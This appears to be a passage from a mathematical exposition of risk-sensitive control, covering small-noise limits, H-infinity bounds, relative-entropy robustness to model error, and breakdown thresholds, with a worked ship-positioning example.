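In 1994, Thordur Runolfsson published an equivalence between exponential-cost control and stochastic games, based on Donsker and Varadhan's theory of large deviations. He started from the probability of unusual long-run behaviour and interpreted the disturbance as the most likely way for that behaviour to arise. Fleming and McEneaney started from the optimal cost and its logarithm, and introduced the disturbance by rewriting a squared gradient. Both routes lead to an average-cost game in which the noise remains. The large-deviations route explains more directly what the disturbance stands for. To let the noise go to zero, Fleming and McEneaney needed slope bounds that do not depend on $\varepsilon$, which they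 could get from the differential equation.

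## The worst-case limit and protection against a wrong model

The game that Fleming and McEneaney associated with their criterion still contains the original noise. As the noise goes to zero, the game becomes a worst-case design problem without probabilities. The same mathematics also bounds a policy's cost when the noise remains and the policy's model is wrong.

### Letting the noise vanish

In the ergodic HJB equation for exponential cost, the noise intensity $\varepsilon$ appears only in the second-derivative term, $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2W)$. As $\varepsilon\to0$ with the attenuation level $\gamma$ fixed, that term vanishes. The squared gradient remains, and with it the opponent's disturbance $v$:

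$$\Lambda_0=\min_u\max_v\Big[\big(f(x,u)+\sigma v\big)\cdot DW+c(x,u)-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2\Big].$$

This equation belongs to a deterministic version of the same game, in which the state moves according to $dx/dt=f(x,u)+\sigma(x)v$.

The opponent remains in the game because the risk parameter $\theta=1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ grows as the noise weakens. For small $\varepsilon$, the noise has a probability of roughly $\exp(-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int|v|^2dt)$ of moving the state as a given disturbance $v$ would. The cost of such a run contributes $\exp(\frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}\int c\,dt)$ to the average. The product of the two is

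$$\exp\Big[\frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}\int_0^T\Big(c-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2\Big)dt\Big].$$

Both exponents grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so the disturbance with the largest integral comes to dominate the average, however improbable it is.

According to Fleming and Sheu, the 1995 paper proves that $\Lambda$ and $W$ converge as $\varepsilon\to0$, that the limit of $W$ solves the deterministic equation in the viscosity sense, and that $\Lambda_0$ is the value of the game.

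If there is no control, $\sigma$ is the identity and the drift is the downhill slope of a function $U$, a result of Fleming and Sheu's gives the limit explicitly:

$$\Lambda_0=\max_x\Big[c(x)-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|DU(x)|^2\Big].$$

The opponent chooses a point and holds the state there by cancelling the drift. Take $U=x^2/2$, which gives the drift $-x$, and let the running cost be $\frac12x^2/(1+x^2)$, which is zero at the origin and always below ½. Maximising the running cost minus the opponent's penalty over $x$ gives $\Lambda_0=\frac12(1-\gamma)^2$ for $\gamma<1$ and $\Lambda_0=0$ for $\gamma\ge1$. At $\gamma=0.5$, the opponent pushes with strength 1 to hold the state at 1, where the running cost is 0.25. Subtracting the penalty of 0.125 leaves a payoff of 0.125. At $\gamma\ge1$, the penalty for holding the state at any nonzero point exceeds the running cost there, so the opponent does not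 push.

Holding the state at $-1$ would serve the opponent equally well. The equation therefore does not fully determine the difference between $W(1)$ and $W(-1)$, so it has several solutions $W$ that differ by more than a constant. For this reason, in their analysis of uncontrolled systems, Fleming and Sheu claim that $W$ converges only along suitable sequences of noise intensities, unless further conditions make the solution unique. The number $\Lambda_0$ is still unique.

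### Why the disturbance sees the control

As in the game with noise, the opponent chooses $v$ knowing $u$. Game theorists call the result the upper value of the game. For the lower value, the controller chooses $u$ knowing $v$.

The order comes from the stochastic problem, where the controller has to choose its action for each short interval before that interval's noise arrives. The exponential average then gives the most weight to the noise that does the most harm given that action. As $\varepsilon\to0$, only the most harmful noise counts, so the limit looks as if the disturbance had responded to the control.

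Fleming states the theorem for a finite horizon and allows the noise coefficient to depend on the control. The optimal certainty equivalent tends to the upper value of the deterministic game, uniformly over bounded sets of starting states. The lower value can be smaller, so a designer who solved the game in the wrong order could underestimate the risk. The two values are equal in Fleming and McEneaney's problem, where the control does not affect the noise.

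### The power gain inequality

Suppose the running cost is $\frac12|z|^2$, where the output $z=h(x)$ collects the quantities that the designer wants to keep small, such as tracking errors. Let the controller follow the policy that is optimal in the deterministic game, and suppose for simplicity that $W$ is smooth. No disturbance can do better than the maximum in the equation, so along any path

$$\frac{d}{dt}W(x_t)=(f+\sigma v)\cdot DW\ \le\ \Lambda_0-\frac12|z|^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2 .$$

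Integrating and rearranging gives

$$\frac12\int_0^T|z|^2dt\ \le\ \gamma^2\,\frac12\int_0^T|v|^2dt+\lambda T+\beta(x_0),$$

with $\lambda=\Lambda_0$. The constant $\beta(x_0)$ is the amount by which $W(x_0)$ exceeds the lowest value of $W$, assuming that $W$ has one. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk-Sensitive Control*, call this the power gain inequality. If the energy of a signal is half the integral of its square, the output energy is at most $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy, plus an allowance that grows with time and a constant that depends on the start. The inequality holds for every disturbance of finite energy, and no probabilities enter it.

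When $\lambda=0$, the bound becomes the H-infinity bound, and a disturbance that eventually stops can cause only finite total output energy. When $\lambda>0$, the output may persist at an average power of up to $\lambda$ even without a disturbance.

In the example with drift $-x$, the output is $x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$. With $\lambda=0$, the bound holds if and only if $\gamma\ge1$. Engineers call this threshold the system's H-infinity norm. At $\gamma=0.5$, a constant push of 1 holds the state at 1, and the output energy grows by 0.25 per unit of time. This rate equals the limit set by the power gain inequality. Half of that limit comes from the disturbance energy and half from $\lambda$.

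Biswas and Borkar quote a theorem for uncontrolled systems that have an equilibrium at the origin and zero output there. For a system starting at the origin, the H-infinity bound holds at level $\gamma$ if and only if the growth rate tends to zero as the noise does. The calculation above shows that the bound holds if the growth rate tends to zero. Conversely, if the bound holds, no disturbance can achieve a positive long-run payoff in the game, and zero disturbance achieves at least zero because the running cost is nonnegative, so the limit is zero. When the drift is $-DU$, Fleming and Sheu reduce the question to whether $\gamma\,|DU(x)|\ge|h(x)|$ at every point.

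Fleming and Sheu also show how quickly the growth rate approaches zero when $\gamma$ is above the threshold. In the example at $\gamma=1.25$, their result gives a growth rate of about $0.31\varepsilon$ for weak noise, compared with an average cost of about $0.25\varepsilon$. Risk aversion therefore still adds about a quarter to the average cost, although both quantities approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

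### How the exponential criterion met H-infinity control

David Jacobson introduced the exponential criterion into stochastic control in 1973, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Dupuis and colleagues credit him with finding the optimal feedback and showing that the problem is equivalent to a deterministic game. These results do not require small noise because $W$ is quadratic in his setting, so its second derivatives are constant and the noise term only adds a constant to the equation. Removing the noise therefore changes the cost but not the gradient of $W$ or the policy.

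H-infinity control began separately. George Zames introduced it in 1981 because designers almost always leave some of a system's dynamics out of their models, and the usual performance criteria gave no guarantee when dynamics were missing. In the linear theory, a designer chooses a number $\gamma$ and looks for a controller that keeps the gain from disturbance to output below $\gamma$ at every frequency. Many controllers usually meet this bound, and *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all of them through two matrix equations, each of the same dimension as the system's state. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, identify the steady-state risk-sensitive controller as the one among them that maximises an entropy integral.

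For a linear system with one disturbance and one output, a formula for Gaussian processes shows what the integral measures. Let $|H(i\omega)|$ be the factor by which the controlled system amplifies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. With running cost $\frac12z^2$, the growth rate is

$$\Lambda=-\frac{\gamma^2\varepsilon}{4\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\log\Big(1-\frac{|H(i\omega)|^2}{\gamma^2}\Big)d\omega .$$

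The entropy is the same integral without the minus sign, apart from a positive factor, so maximising the entropy minimises the growth rate. The logarithm makes sense only if the amplification stays below $\gamma$, which is the H-infinity requirement. That requirement concerns only the highest peak of $|H|$. The integral also counts the amplification at all other frequencies, so minimising it is a way to choose among the controllers that meet the H-infinity bound. As $\gamma\to\infty$, the integral tends to the ordinary average cost.

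These results concerned linear systems. Dupuis and colleagues list a 1992 paper by Matthew James and a 1995 paper by Fleming and McEneaney among the works that connected risk-sensitive control with robust control of nonlinear systems. *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (James, Baras and Elliott, 1994) treats a controller that sees the state only through imperfect measurements. Over a finite horizon, the small-noise limit is again a deterministic game, but the controller now has only partial information.

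### The cost of being wrong

Real systems have noise that does not vanish, and for them the exponential criterion offers a different guarantee. Let $P$ be the design model, which the designer used to compute the growth rate of a policy, and let $Q$ be the true behaviour of the system under the same policy. The relative entropy

$$R(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big]$$

is the expected logarithm of how much more probable the observed run is under $Q$ than under $P$. It is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise.

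For any random cost $C$, define a third model $Q^*$ by giving each run $e^{\theta C}$ times its weight under $P$ and rescaling. Expanding the definitions gives

$$\theta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-R(Q\,\|\,P)=\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta C}\big]-R(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative, so dropping it yields

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ \le\ \frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\theta C}\big]+\frac1\theta R(Q\,\|\,P),$$

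with equality when $Q=Q^*$. The certainty equivalent is therefore the highest value that the expected cost minus $1/\theta$ times the relative entropy can reach under any model.

Now let $C$ be the total cost up to time $T$, divide by $T$ and let $T$ grow. If $r$ is the relative entropy per unit of time, then

$$\text{true average cost}\ \le\ \Lambda(\theta)+\frac{r}{\theta}.$$

The left side is an ordinary average in the true system. The growth rate on the right depends only on the design model, so the designer can compute it without knowing how the model is wrong.

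Chain A, the two-state example whose bad state costs 1 per step, provides a test. The design model makes each step bad with probability 0.1. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, so that the true average cost is 0.2. The relative entropy per step is

$$r=0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9}=0.0444 .$$

At $\theta=1$ the growth rate is 0.159, and the bound is 0.203. At $\theta=\log2.25\approx0.81$, the reweighted probability of a bad step is $0.1\times2.25/1.125=0.2$, which equals the true probability, so the bound is exactly 0.2. The table also shows the bound for chain B when its true model differs from the design model by the same $r$. Chain B has the same average cost but much longer bad spells.

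| θ | Growth rate of chain A | Bound for chain A | Bound for chain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.106 | 0.476 | 0.734 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.904 |
| 0.81 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.203 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.269 | 0.975 |

A small $\theta$ increases the model error's contribution to the bound, and a large one increases the growth rate. The lowest bound over all $\theta$ is the highest average cost that any model error of size $r$ can cause. For the same $r$, this cost is 0.2 in chain A and about 0.73 in chain B, where the lowest bound occurs at $\theta\approx0.12$. The model that reaches this cost in chain B enters the bad state with probability of about 0.05 instead of 0.01 and leaves it with probability 0.018 instead of 0.09.

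A designer who can estimate the size of the likely model error can therefore choose $\theta$ by minimising the bound. An $r$ of 0.0444 per step is a noticeable error. Over 100 steps the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages 4.4, so the data are typically about 85 times as likely under the true model as under the wrong one. For small errors, a quick estimate replaces the growth rate with the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the long-run variance $s^2$ per step. The best $\theta$ is then about $\sqrt{2r}/s$, and the bound is the mean plus $s\sqrt{2r}$. This yields 0.19 for chain A, close to the exact 0.2, but only 0.49 for chain B, whose cost has a long upper tail.

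### Errors in the drift

For a diffusion, suppose that the true system has the drift $f+\sigma v$ instead of $f$. The relative entropy per unit of time is the long-run average of $|v|^2/(2\varepsilon)$. Dividing by $\theta=1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ turns the bound into

$$\text{true average cost}\ \le\ \Lambda+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\times\text{average of }|v|^2 .$$

With running cost $\frac12|z|^2$, this is the power gain inequality again, but with noise present and with bounds on averages instead of guarantees for individual paths. The opponent's penalty in the game is thus the amount that a model error adds to the bound.

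Dupuis and colleagues point out that $v$ can be an outside signal unrelated to the noise. It can also be a function of the state, in which case it represents an error in the designer's model of the drift, or it can depend on the past.

The uncontrolled backlog from the previous section returns to its usual level at 50% an hour and has a growth rate of 1.28 at $\gamma=1.25$. If the true inflow is one unit an hour higher than the model assumes, the backlog averages 2 units above its usual level, and the average cost is 2 an hour. The bound on this cost is $1.28+0.78=2.06$. If the inflow is 1.28 units an hour higher, the bound is 2.56, which equals the true average cost.

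The designer doesn't need the design model's rare-event probabilities to be correct, because the duality uses them only to compute a bound on an ordinary average in the true system. Dupuis and colleagues admit that this robustness may seem surprising, since the small-noise limit is based on large deviations, which are among the most delicate calculations in probability. A small change in the model can greatly change the probability of a rare run.

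### A price on each transition

The same equivalence holds for Markov decision processes. In 2012, Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved it for a finite horizon by applying the duality at each step of the Bellman recursion:

$$\frac1\theta\log\sum_yP(y\mid x,u)\,e^{\theta V(y)}=\max_q\Big[\sum_yq(y)V(y)-\frac1\theta R\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,u)\big)\Big].$$

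An opponent replaces the transition probabilities in every state with some $q$ and pays $1/\theta$ times the relative entropy of each replacement. Minimising the expected exponential cost leads to the same policy as minimising the worst case of the expected cost minus these payments. (Osogami's formulas print the risk parameter as the price, but his definition of the certainty equivalent requires its reciprocal.)

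The machine rented for two days illustrates this protection. At $\theta=0.5$, the risk-averse policy services a good machine on the second day, at a cost of 4. If the operator ran it instead, the opponent would raise the probability of wear from 0.5 to 0.953, and the expected return charge would rise from 3 to 5.72. Subtracting the opponent's penalty of 1.00 leaves 4.71, which is more than the cost of servicing. If the true probability of wear is $p$ on both days, the risk-neutral policy costs $10p-6p^2$ on average, starting from a good machine, while the risk-averse policy costs at most 4. The risk-averse policy is therefore better on average for every $p$ between ⅔ and 1, but worse at the modelled value of ½.

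Osogami also allows the running cost to be random, with a distribution the designer may have misspecified. The corresponding criterion replaces each random cost with its certainty equivalent, then applies the exponential criterion to the total. He argues that the equivalence helps both robust and risk-sensitive control. Robust problems with uncertain transition probabilities are often intractable or lead to overcautious policies, while a designer can solve the exponential problem by ordinary dynamic programming.

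For systems that never stop, Biswas and Borkar quote a corresponding formula for finite chains. The optimal growth rate is the value of a game whose payoff is the long-run average of the running cost minus $1/\theta$ times the relative entropy of each transition. The opponent picks the transition matrix itself, before any action, so the controller influences only the running cost and the opponent's penalty. The order of moves does not affect the value, provided the controller may randomise.

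The exponential criterion penalizes the opponent, whereas another common form of robustness imposes no penalty but keeps the opponent within a limit. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) show in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that conditional value at risk corresponds to such a limit, a fixed budget for model errors.

### Feedback loops

The disturbance caused by a model error often depends on the system's own behavior. For example, an aircraft's motion bends its wings, and the bent wings change the motion. If the designer leaves this flexing out of the model, it becomes part of the disturbance $v$, which then depends on the output. The size of $v$ is therefore not known in advance, and the bound on the average cost does not immediately give a number.

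The classical small-gain theorem, which goes back to work by Zames in 1966, deals with such loops, and Dupuis and colleagues prove a stochastic version. In their version, two systems drive each other. Each has its own noise, may receive an outside signal, and satisfies the power gain inequality on average with its own constants, $\gamma_1,\lambda_1$ and $\gamma_2,\lambda_2$. If $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$ and the outside signals have finite average power, then every signal in the loop has finite average power. The two inequalities hold if the growth rates at levels $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are finite.

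Without outside signals the proof takes two lines. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the expected output energies up to time $T$. Each system's output is the other's input, apart from a sign, so

$$Z_1\le\gamma_1^2Z_2+\lambda_1T+\beta_1,\qquad Z_2\le\gamma_2^2Z_1+\lambda_2T+\beta_2 .$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first, collecting the terms in $Z_1$ and dividing by $T$ gives, in the limit,

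$$\text{average power of output 1}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_1+\gamma_1^2\lambda_2}{1-\gamma_1^2\gamma_2^2}.$$

Energy that travels once round the loop shrinks by the factor $\gamma_1^2\gamma_2^2$, and summing over all the rounds gives the denominator. Outside signals complicate this because the energy of a sum can exceed the sum of the energies. Dupuis and colleagues use the inequality $(a+b)^2\le(1+1/\alpha)a^2+(1+\alpha)b^2$, which enlarges the loop factor to $(1+\alpha)^2\gamma_1^2\gamma_2^2$. Since $\gamma_1\gamma_2$ is below 1, a small enough positive $\alpha$ keeps this factor below 1.

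Stability alone may be of little use when the product is close to 1. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, $\gamma_1=1.5$ and $\gamma_2=0.3$, the bound on the first output's power is 4.1. Doubling $\gamma_2$ to 0.6 raises the bound to 17.1.

Their second theorem treats an error that is a function of the present state. The output is the state itself, $\sigma$ is the identity, and the true drift differs from the modelled one by $\Delta(x)$, with $|\Delta(x)|^2\le C_1|x|^2+C_2$. If the growth rate $\Lambda$ for the running cost $\frac12|x|^2$ is finite and $\gamma^2C_1<1$, the true system has finite average power. To prove this, they put $v=\Delta(x)$ into the power gain inequality. The right side then contains $\gamma^2C_1$ times the left side, and solving for the left side gives

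$$\text{average of }\tfrac12|x|^2\ \le\ \frac{\Lambda+\tfrac12\gamma^2C_2}{1-\gamma^2C_1}.$$

The drift error may grow with distance from the origin at any rate below $1/\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ allows larger errors, but only as long as the growth rate stays finite. For the linear drift $-x$, the growth rate is finite for every $\gamma>1$, so the theorem covers every error that grows more slowly than $|x|$. It cannot cover every error that grows as fast as $|x|$, because $\Delta(x)=x$ would cancel the drift and nothing would bring the state back.

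Both theorems apply to the closed loop under any policy with a finite growth rate, including an optimal risk-sensitive policy if one exists.

### Which errors the bound leaves out

The bound is useful only if the relative entropy is finite, and the relative entropy is infinite if the true system can do something to which the design model gives zero probability. Suppose that 1% of the steps in chain A end in an accident that costs 100, and the design model leaves this accident out. The true average cost is about 1.1, but the bound is infinite for every $\theta$. If the designer includes the accident with a probability of one in a million, which is 10,000 times too low, the relative entropy falls to 0.082 per step and the bound at $\theta=0.1$ is 1.14, close to the true cost. The same restriction applies to Osogami's opponent, who can change the probability of a transition but cannot introduce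 one that the design model excludes.

Even small errors in the diffusion coefficient $\sigma$ also fall outside the bound. Anyone who records the path finely enough can work out $\sigma$ exactly from the size of the short movements, and two models with different values of $\sigma$ never produce the same path. If the true noise is 10% stronger than in the model, each recorded movement adds about 0.0097 to the relative entropy. Ten measurements a second add 0.097 a second and a thousand add 9.7, so in continuous time the relative entropy is infinite. This is a serious gap because, as Dupuis and colleagues note, the diffusion coefficient is hard to estimate in many applications. They add that without finite relative entropy, no bound of this type can hold for all bounded continuous costs.

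As a partial remedy, Dupuis and colleagues change the design model. In a one-dimensional example with $\varepsilon=1$, the true coefficient may be either $a$ or a larger value $A$. The new model switches between the two at random times, independently of the Brownian motion, and the designer computes the growth rate for this switching system. A true system whose coefficient is always $A$ is then one possible run of the model. If the model leaves $A$ at rate $\eta$, it stays there up to time $T$ with probability $e^{-\eta T}$, so the relative entropy is $\eta T$ and the bound rises by $\gamma^2\eta$ per unit of time. (The paper gives the added term up to time $T$ as $T$, which is correct only if $\gamma^2\eta=1$.) The same growth rate also covers a constant coefficient $a$, systems that switch between the two values, and errors in the drift on top of any of these. They did not examine whether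 this is the best design model, and a different range of coefficients would need a different one.

Even when the relative entropy is finite, the guarantee limits only the true system's expected cost, not its exponential cost. A designer who chose the criterion to avoid rare disasters therefore cannot conclude that they are as rare in reality as in the model.

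## A worked linear example, and when the criterion is finite

The bounds for a wrong model hold only if the growth rate is finite, and it may be infinite when the running cost can grow without limit. A linear system with a quadratic cost has explicit formulas for its growth rate and best policy, which show when the growth rate becomes infinite.

### A ship holding its position

Suppose a ship has to stay at a fixed point on a line. Its position relative to that point is $x$, the controller sets its velocity $u$, and waves add noise:

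$$dx=u\,dt+dw,\qquad c(x,u)=\tfrac12(x^2+u^2).$$

The noise intensity $\varepsilon$ is 1, so $\theta=1/\gamma^2$. The ergodic HJB equation for exponential cost becomes

$$\Lambda=\min_u\Big[\tfrac12W''+uW'+\tfrac{\theta}{2}(W')^2+\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12u^2\Big].$$

The best action is $u=-W'$, which leaves

$$\Lambda=\tfrac12W''-\tfrac12(1-\theta)(W')^2+\tfrac12x^2 .$$

Now try $W=\tfrac12Px^2$, so that $W'=Px$ and $W''=P$. The terms in $x^2$ cancel only if $(1-\theta)P^2=1$. Taking the positive root gives

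$$P=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\theta}},\qquad u=-Px,\qquad \Lambda=\frac P2=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1-\theta}} .$$

The best policy steers the ship back at a speed equal to its distance times a constant, called the feedback gain. For any gain $k$, the position has a long-run variance of $1/(2k)$, so the ordinary average cost is $(1+k^2)/(4k)$.

| | θ → 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback gain | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 5 |
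| Growth rate Λ | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary average cost | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.625 | 1.3 |
| Part due to control effort | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Lowest γ² in the disturbance bound | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Average cost with a current of 1 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.82 |

A higher gain buys protection against disturbances that the model leaves out. A steady current $v$ shifts the ship's average position by $v/k$ and adds $\tfrac12\gamma^2v^2$ to the average cost, with

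$$\gamma^2=\frac{1+k^2}{k^2}.$$

No other disturbance of the same average power does more harm, so this is also the lowest $\gamma^2$ for which the H-infinity bound holds with gain $k$.

Raising a low gain reduces $\gamma^2$ with little increase in average cost. Going from 1 to 1.41 lowers $\gamma^2$ by a quarter and raises the average cost by 6%. Going from 2 to 5 lowers $\gamma^2$ by only a sixth and more than doubles the average cost, nearly all of which is then control effort. Gain 2 gives a lower cost than gain 1 if the current is stronger than about 0.58, but gain 5 gives a lower cost than gain 2 only if the current is stronger than about 2.5. No gain brings $\gamma^2$ down to 1, because holding the ship against a current $v$ takes a control of size $v$, which alone adds $\tfrac12v^2$ to the cost.

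At $\theta=0.96$, the controller steers the ship back at $5x$ while the opponent in the equivalent game pushes it outwards at $\theta Px=4.8x$, so the net pull back is only $0.2x$. In the runs that determine the growth rate, the variance of the ship's position is 2.5, compared with 0.1 in ordinary operation.

### Breakdown

The optimal growth rate tends to infinity as $\theta$ approaches 1. Since a policy's growth rate never falls as $\theta$ rises, every policy has an infinite growth rate for all $\theta \ge 1$. Biswas and Borkar use the term "breakdown" for when even the best policy's expected exponential cost becomes infinite.

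Breakdown can occur although every single run has a finite cost. A normally distributed disturbance of size $w$ has a density proportional to $e^{-w^2/2}$. If it causes a cost of $\tfrac12qw^2$, its contribution to the average exponential is proportional to $e^{-(1-\theta q)w^2/2}$, and the sum over all $w$ is finite only if $\theta q<1$. For a whole run, $q$ is the largest possible ratio of the integral of $x^2+u^2$ to the integral of the squared disturbance. Under gain $k$ this ratio rises with the length of the run towards $(1+k^2)/k^2$. The gain therefore keeps the growth rate finite up to

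$$\theta=\frac{k^2}{1+k^2},$$

which is the reciprocal of the $\gamma^2$ in the table. The risk-neutral gain of 1 fails above $\theta=0.5$. The gain of 5 fails above 0.962, only just beyond the value of 0.96 for which it is optimal.

Beyond the limit, the criterion fails at a definite time. Under a fixed gain, the average exponential up to time $T$ has the form $e^{\frac12A(T)x^2+B(T)}$, where $A(0)=0$ and

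$$\frac{dA}{dT}=A^2-2kA+\theta(1+k^2).$$

If the right-hand side is positive for every $A$, then $A$ reaches infinity in finite time. With gain 1, this takes 21.2 units of time at $\theta=0.51$ and 3.6 at $\theta=0.75$. The ship is as stable as before, with an average cost of 0.5. Simulating it would not reveal the problem, because the average over finitely many runs is always finite.

For the best policy on a finite horizon $T$, the coefficient $P$ satisfies $dP/dT=1-(1-\theta)P^2$. When $\theta>1$, $P$ becomes infinite at $T=\pi/(2\sqrt{\theta-1})$, which is about 3.1 units of time for $\theta=1.25$. When $\theta=1$, $P=T$, and the certainty equivalent of the total cost is $T^2/4$ for a ship that starts at its target. The criterion is then finite on every finite horizon, but the cost per unit of time is $T/4$, which grows without bound.

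*Coordinated Mean-Field Control for Systemic Risk* (2025) finds the same pattern in a game against an adversary. If either of two adversary parameters exceeds its threshold, no control policy has a finite cost beyond a critical horizon. *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) reports a critical horizon for a one-dimensional system with a cost on position only at the final time. Breakdown can therefore occur without a running cost on the state.

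For the ship, the weight on the position doesn't affect the threshold. With control cost $\tfrac12Ru^2$ and noise intensity $\varepsilon$, the threshold is $\theta=1/(\varepsilon R)$, so doubling either $R$ or $\varepsilon$ halves it. The threshold is higher for a system that returns toward zero without control. With drift $-ax+u$ and the original costs, the growth rate stays finite up to $\theta=1+a^2$.

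Feedback keeps the ship's average exponential finite on every horizon. If the controller fixed its actions in advance, the average would be infinite on horizons longer than $\pi/(2\sqrt\theta)$, which is 2.2 at $\theta=0.5$. Controls chosen in advance shift the states without changing how fast the cost grows with the noise. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) accordingly gives a threshold for linear systems in discrete time that depends on how the noise affects the states and on the state cost, but not on the controls.

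In practice, limits on the controls can make the criterion infinite. Suppose the ship's speed cannot exceed 1. Steering home at full speed still gives an average cost of 0.75, but the growth rate is infinite for every positive $\theta$. The opponent can hold the ship at any distance $R$ by pushing with strength 1. The penalty for this push does not depend on $R$, while the running cost grows like $\tfrac12R^2$. *Infinite horizon risk-sensitive control of diffusions without any blanket stability assumptions* (Arapostathis and Biswas, 2016) reports that the growth rate is generally infinite when the running cost is unbounded and the drift and noise coefficients are bounded. The linear formula assumes unlimited controls, so the finite value it gives is wrong for a ship with limited engines.

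Peter Whittle developed the theory of linear systems with quadratic costs in the 1980s and in a 1990 book. He called the threshold "neurotic breakdown" because a controller that is too pessimistic expects an infinite cost whatever it does. He also extended Jacobson's results to controllers that observe the state only through noisy measurements. In the risk-neutral problem, such a controller can estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were exact. Whittle showed that a risk-sensitive controller can work similarly, but must shift its estimate towards states with high future costs.

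### Two growth rates from one equation

Even when the growth rate is finite, solving the equation may not be enough to find it. With a fixed gain $k$, substituting $W=\tfrac12px^2$ into the equation gives

$$\theta p^2-2kp+1+k^2=0,\qquad \Lambda=\frac p2=\frac{k\pm\sqrt{k^2-\theta(1+k^2)}}{2\theta}.$$

For gain 1 and $\theta=0.25$, the two solutions have $\Lambda\approx0.586$ and $\Lambda\approx3.41$. Both are smooth and make $\psi=e^{\theta W}$ positive. A finite chain whose states all communicate cannot have two positive solutions with different growth rates.

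The true growth rate is 0.586, which we can check by adding each solution's disturbance $v=\theta px$. For the smaller solution, $v=0.29x$ and the disturbed ship has drift $-0.71x$, so it keeps returning. For the larger one, $v=1.71x$ and the drift is $+0.71x$, so the ship moves ever farther away. As before, the average exponential equals $e^{\theta\Lambda T}\,e^{\theta W(x_0)}\,\mathbb{E}^v[e^{-\theta W(x_T)}]$ for either solution. With the smaller solution, the last factor converges to a constant. With the larger one, it shrinks like $e^{-0.707T}$ because the disturbed ship ends up where $W$ is very large. Dividing 0.707 by $\theta$ gives 2.83, and subtracting this from the larger solution's $\Lambda$ of 3.41 leaves 0.586.

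The larger solution gives the largest quadratic final cost for which the criterion stays finite on every horizon. If the final cost is $\tfrac12p_Tx^2$ with $p_T$ above 6.83 (twice 3.41), the average exponential becomes infinite on a long enough horizon. If $p_T$ is below 6.83, working backwards from the end leads to the correct solution.

The equation also has many solutions that are not quadratic. *On the structure of solutions of ergodic type Bellman equation* (Kaise and Sheu, 2006) studies equations in which the squared gradient has a positive coefficient, as it does under a fixed policy. Under conditions that the ship with gain 1 meets at $\theta=0.25$, the paper proves that the equation has a smooth solution if and only if $\Lambda$ is at least some number $\Lambda^*$. At $\Lambda^*$ the solution is unique up to a constant, and the disturbed system settles into a long-run distribution.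 For every larger $\Lambda$, the disturbed system eventually leaves every bounded region and never returns. For this ship, $\Lambda^*$ is 0.586.

But the smallest $\Lambda$ is not always the correct one. When the controller optimises and $\theta$ is small, the squared gradient has a negative coefficient, and Kaise and Sheu find that solutions exist only for $\Lambda\le\Lambda^*$. In the ship's original equation at $\theta=0.75$, the roots $P=2$ and $P=-2$ give $\Lambda=1$ and $\Lambda=-1$. The correct value is $\Lambda=1$, because a nonnegative cost cannot have a negative growth rate. The policy for $P=-2$ would also steer the ship away from its target.

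The smallest $\Lambda$ can differ from the true growth rate even under a fixed policy. Suppose a system drifts to the right at speed 1 with noise of intensity 1, and its running cost is 1 everywhere, so its growth rate is 1. At $\theta=1$, however, $W=-x$ solves the equation with $\Lambda=\tfrac12$, because the corresponding disturbance cancels the drift. Biswas and Borkar cite a published example of the same gap, and Kaise and Sheu leave open the question of when $\Lambda^*$ is the optimal growth rate. Proving that it is requires a condition ensuring that the state does not escape to infinity, or that the running cost is high far away.

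### Theorems for unbounded costs

Fleming and McEneaney's 1995 theorem gives this assurance by assuming asymptotic flatness, the condition that makes two copies of the system converge. It also assumes that $\sigma$ is constant and that the running cost and its slope are bounded. The ship's quadratic cost and its slope are both unbounded. The ship also isn't asymptotically flat, for the same reason that Brownian motion without drift isn't.

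McEneaney and Ito (1997), in *Infinite time-horizon risk sensitive systems with quadratic growth*, dropped the bound on the cost and let it grow quadratically so that the nonlinear theory would include the linear-quadratic case. They called the difficulties "surprisingly formidable" and reported that the equation typically has several smooth solutions, as it does for the ship with gain 1.

A theorem from Hideo Nagai's 1996 work on breakdown, which Biswas and Borkar restate, covers the ship. It does not require asymptotic flatness or limits on cost and actions, and it lets $\sigma$ vary with the state. It instead requires that the cost grow without limit in every direction, that the noise act in every direction, and that large controls cost much more than the push they provide. The main requirement is that the coefficient of the squared gradient stay negative after adding the risk term, so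 that control outweighs noise in every direction. For the ship this coefficient is $-\tfrac12(1-\theta)$, so the condition is $\theta<1$, the range without breakdown. Then only one solution, up to a constant, has $W$ tending to infinity with distance, which excludes the negative root. If the quadratic term is also proportional to $-a\,DW\cdot DW$, as it is here, then $\Lambda$ is the optimal growth rate.

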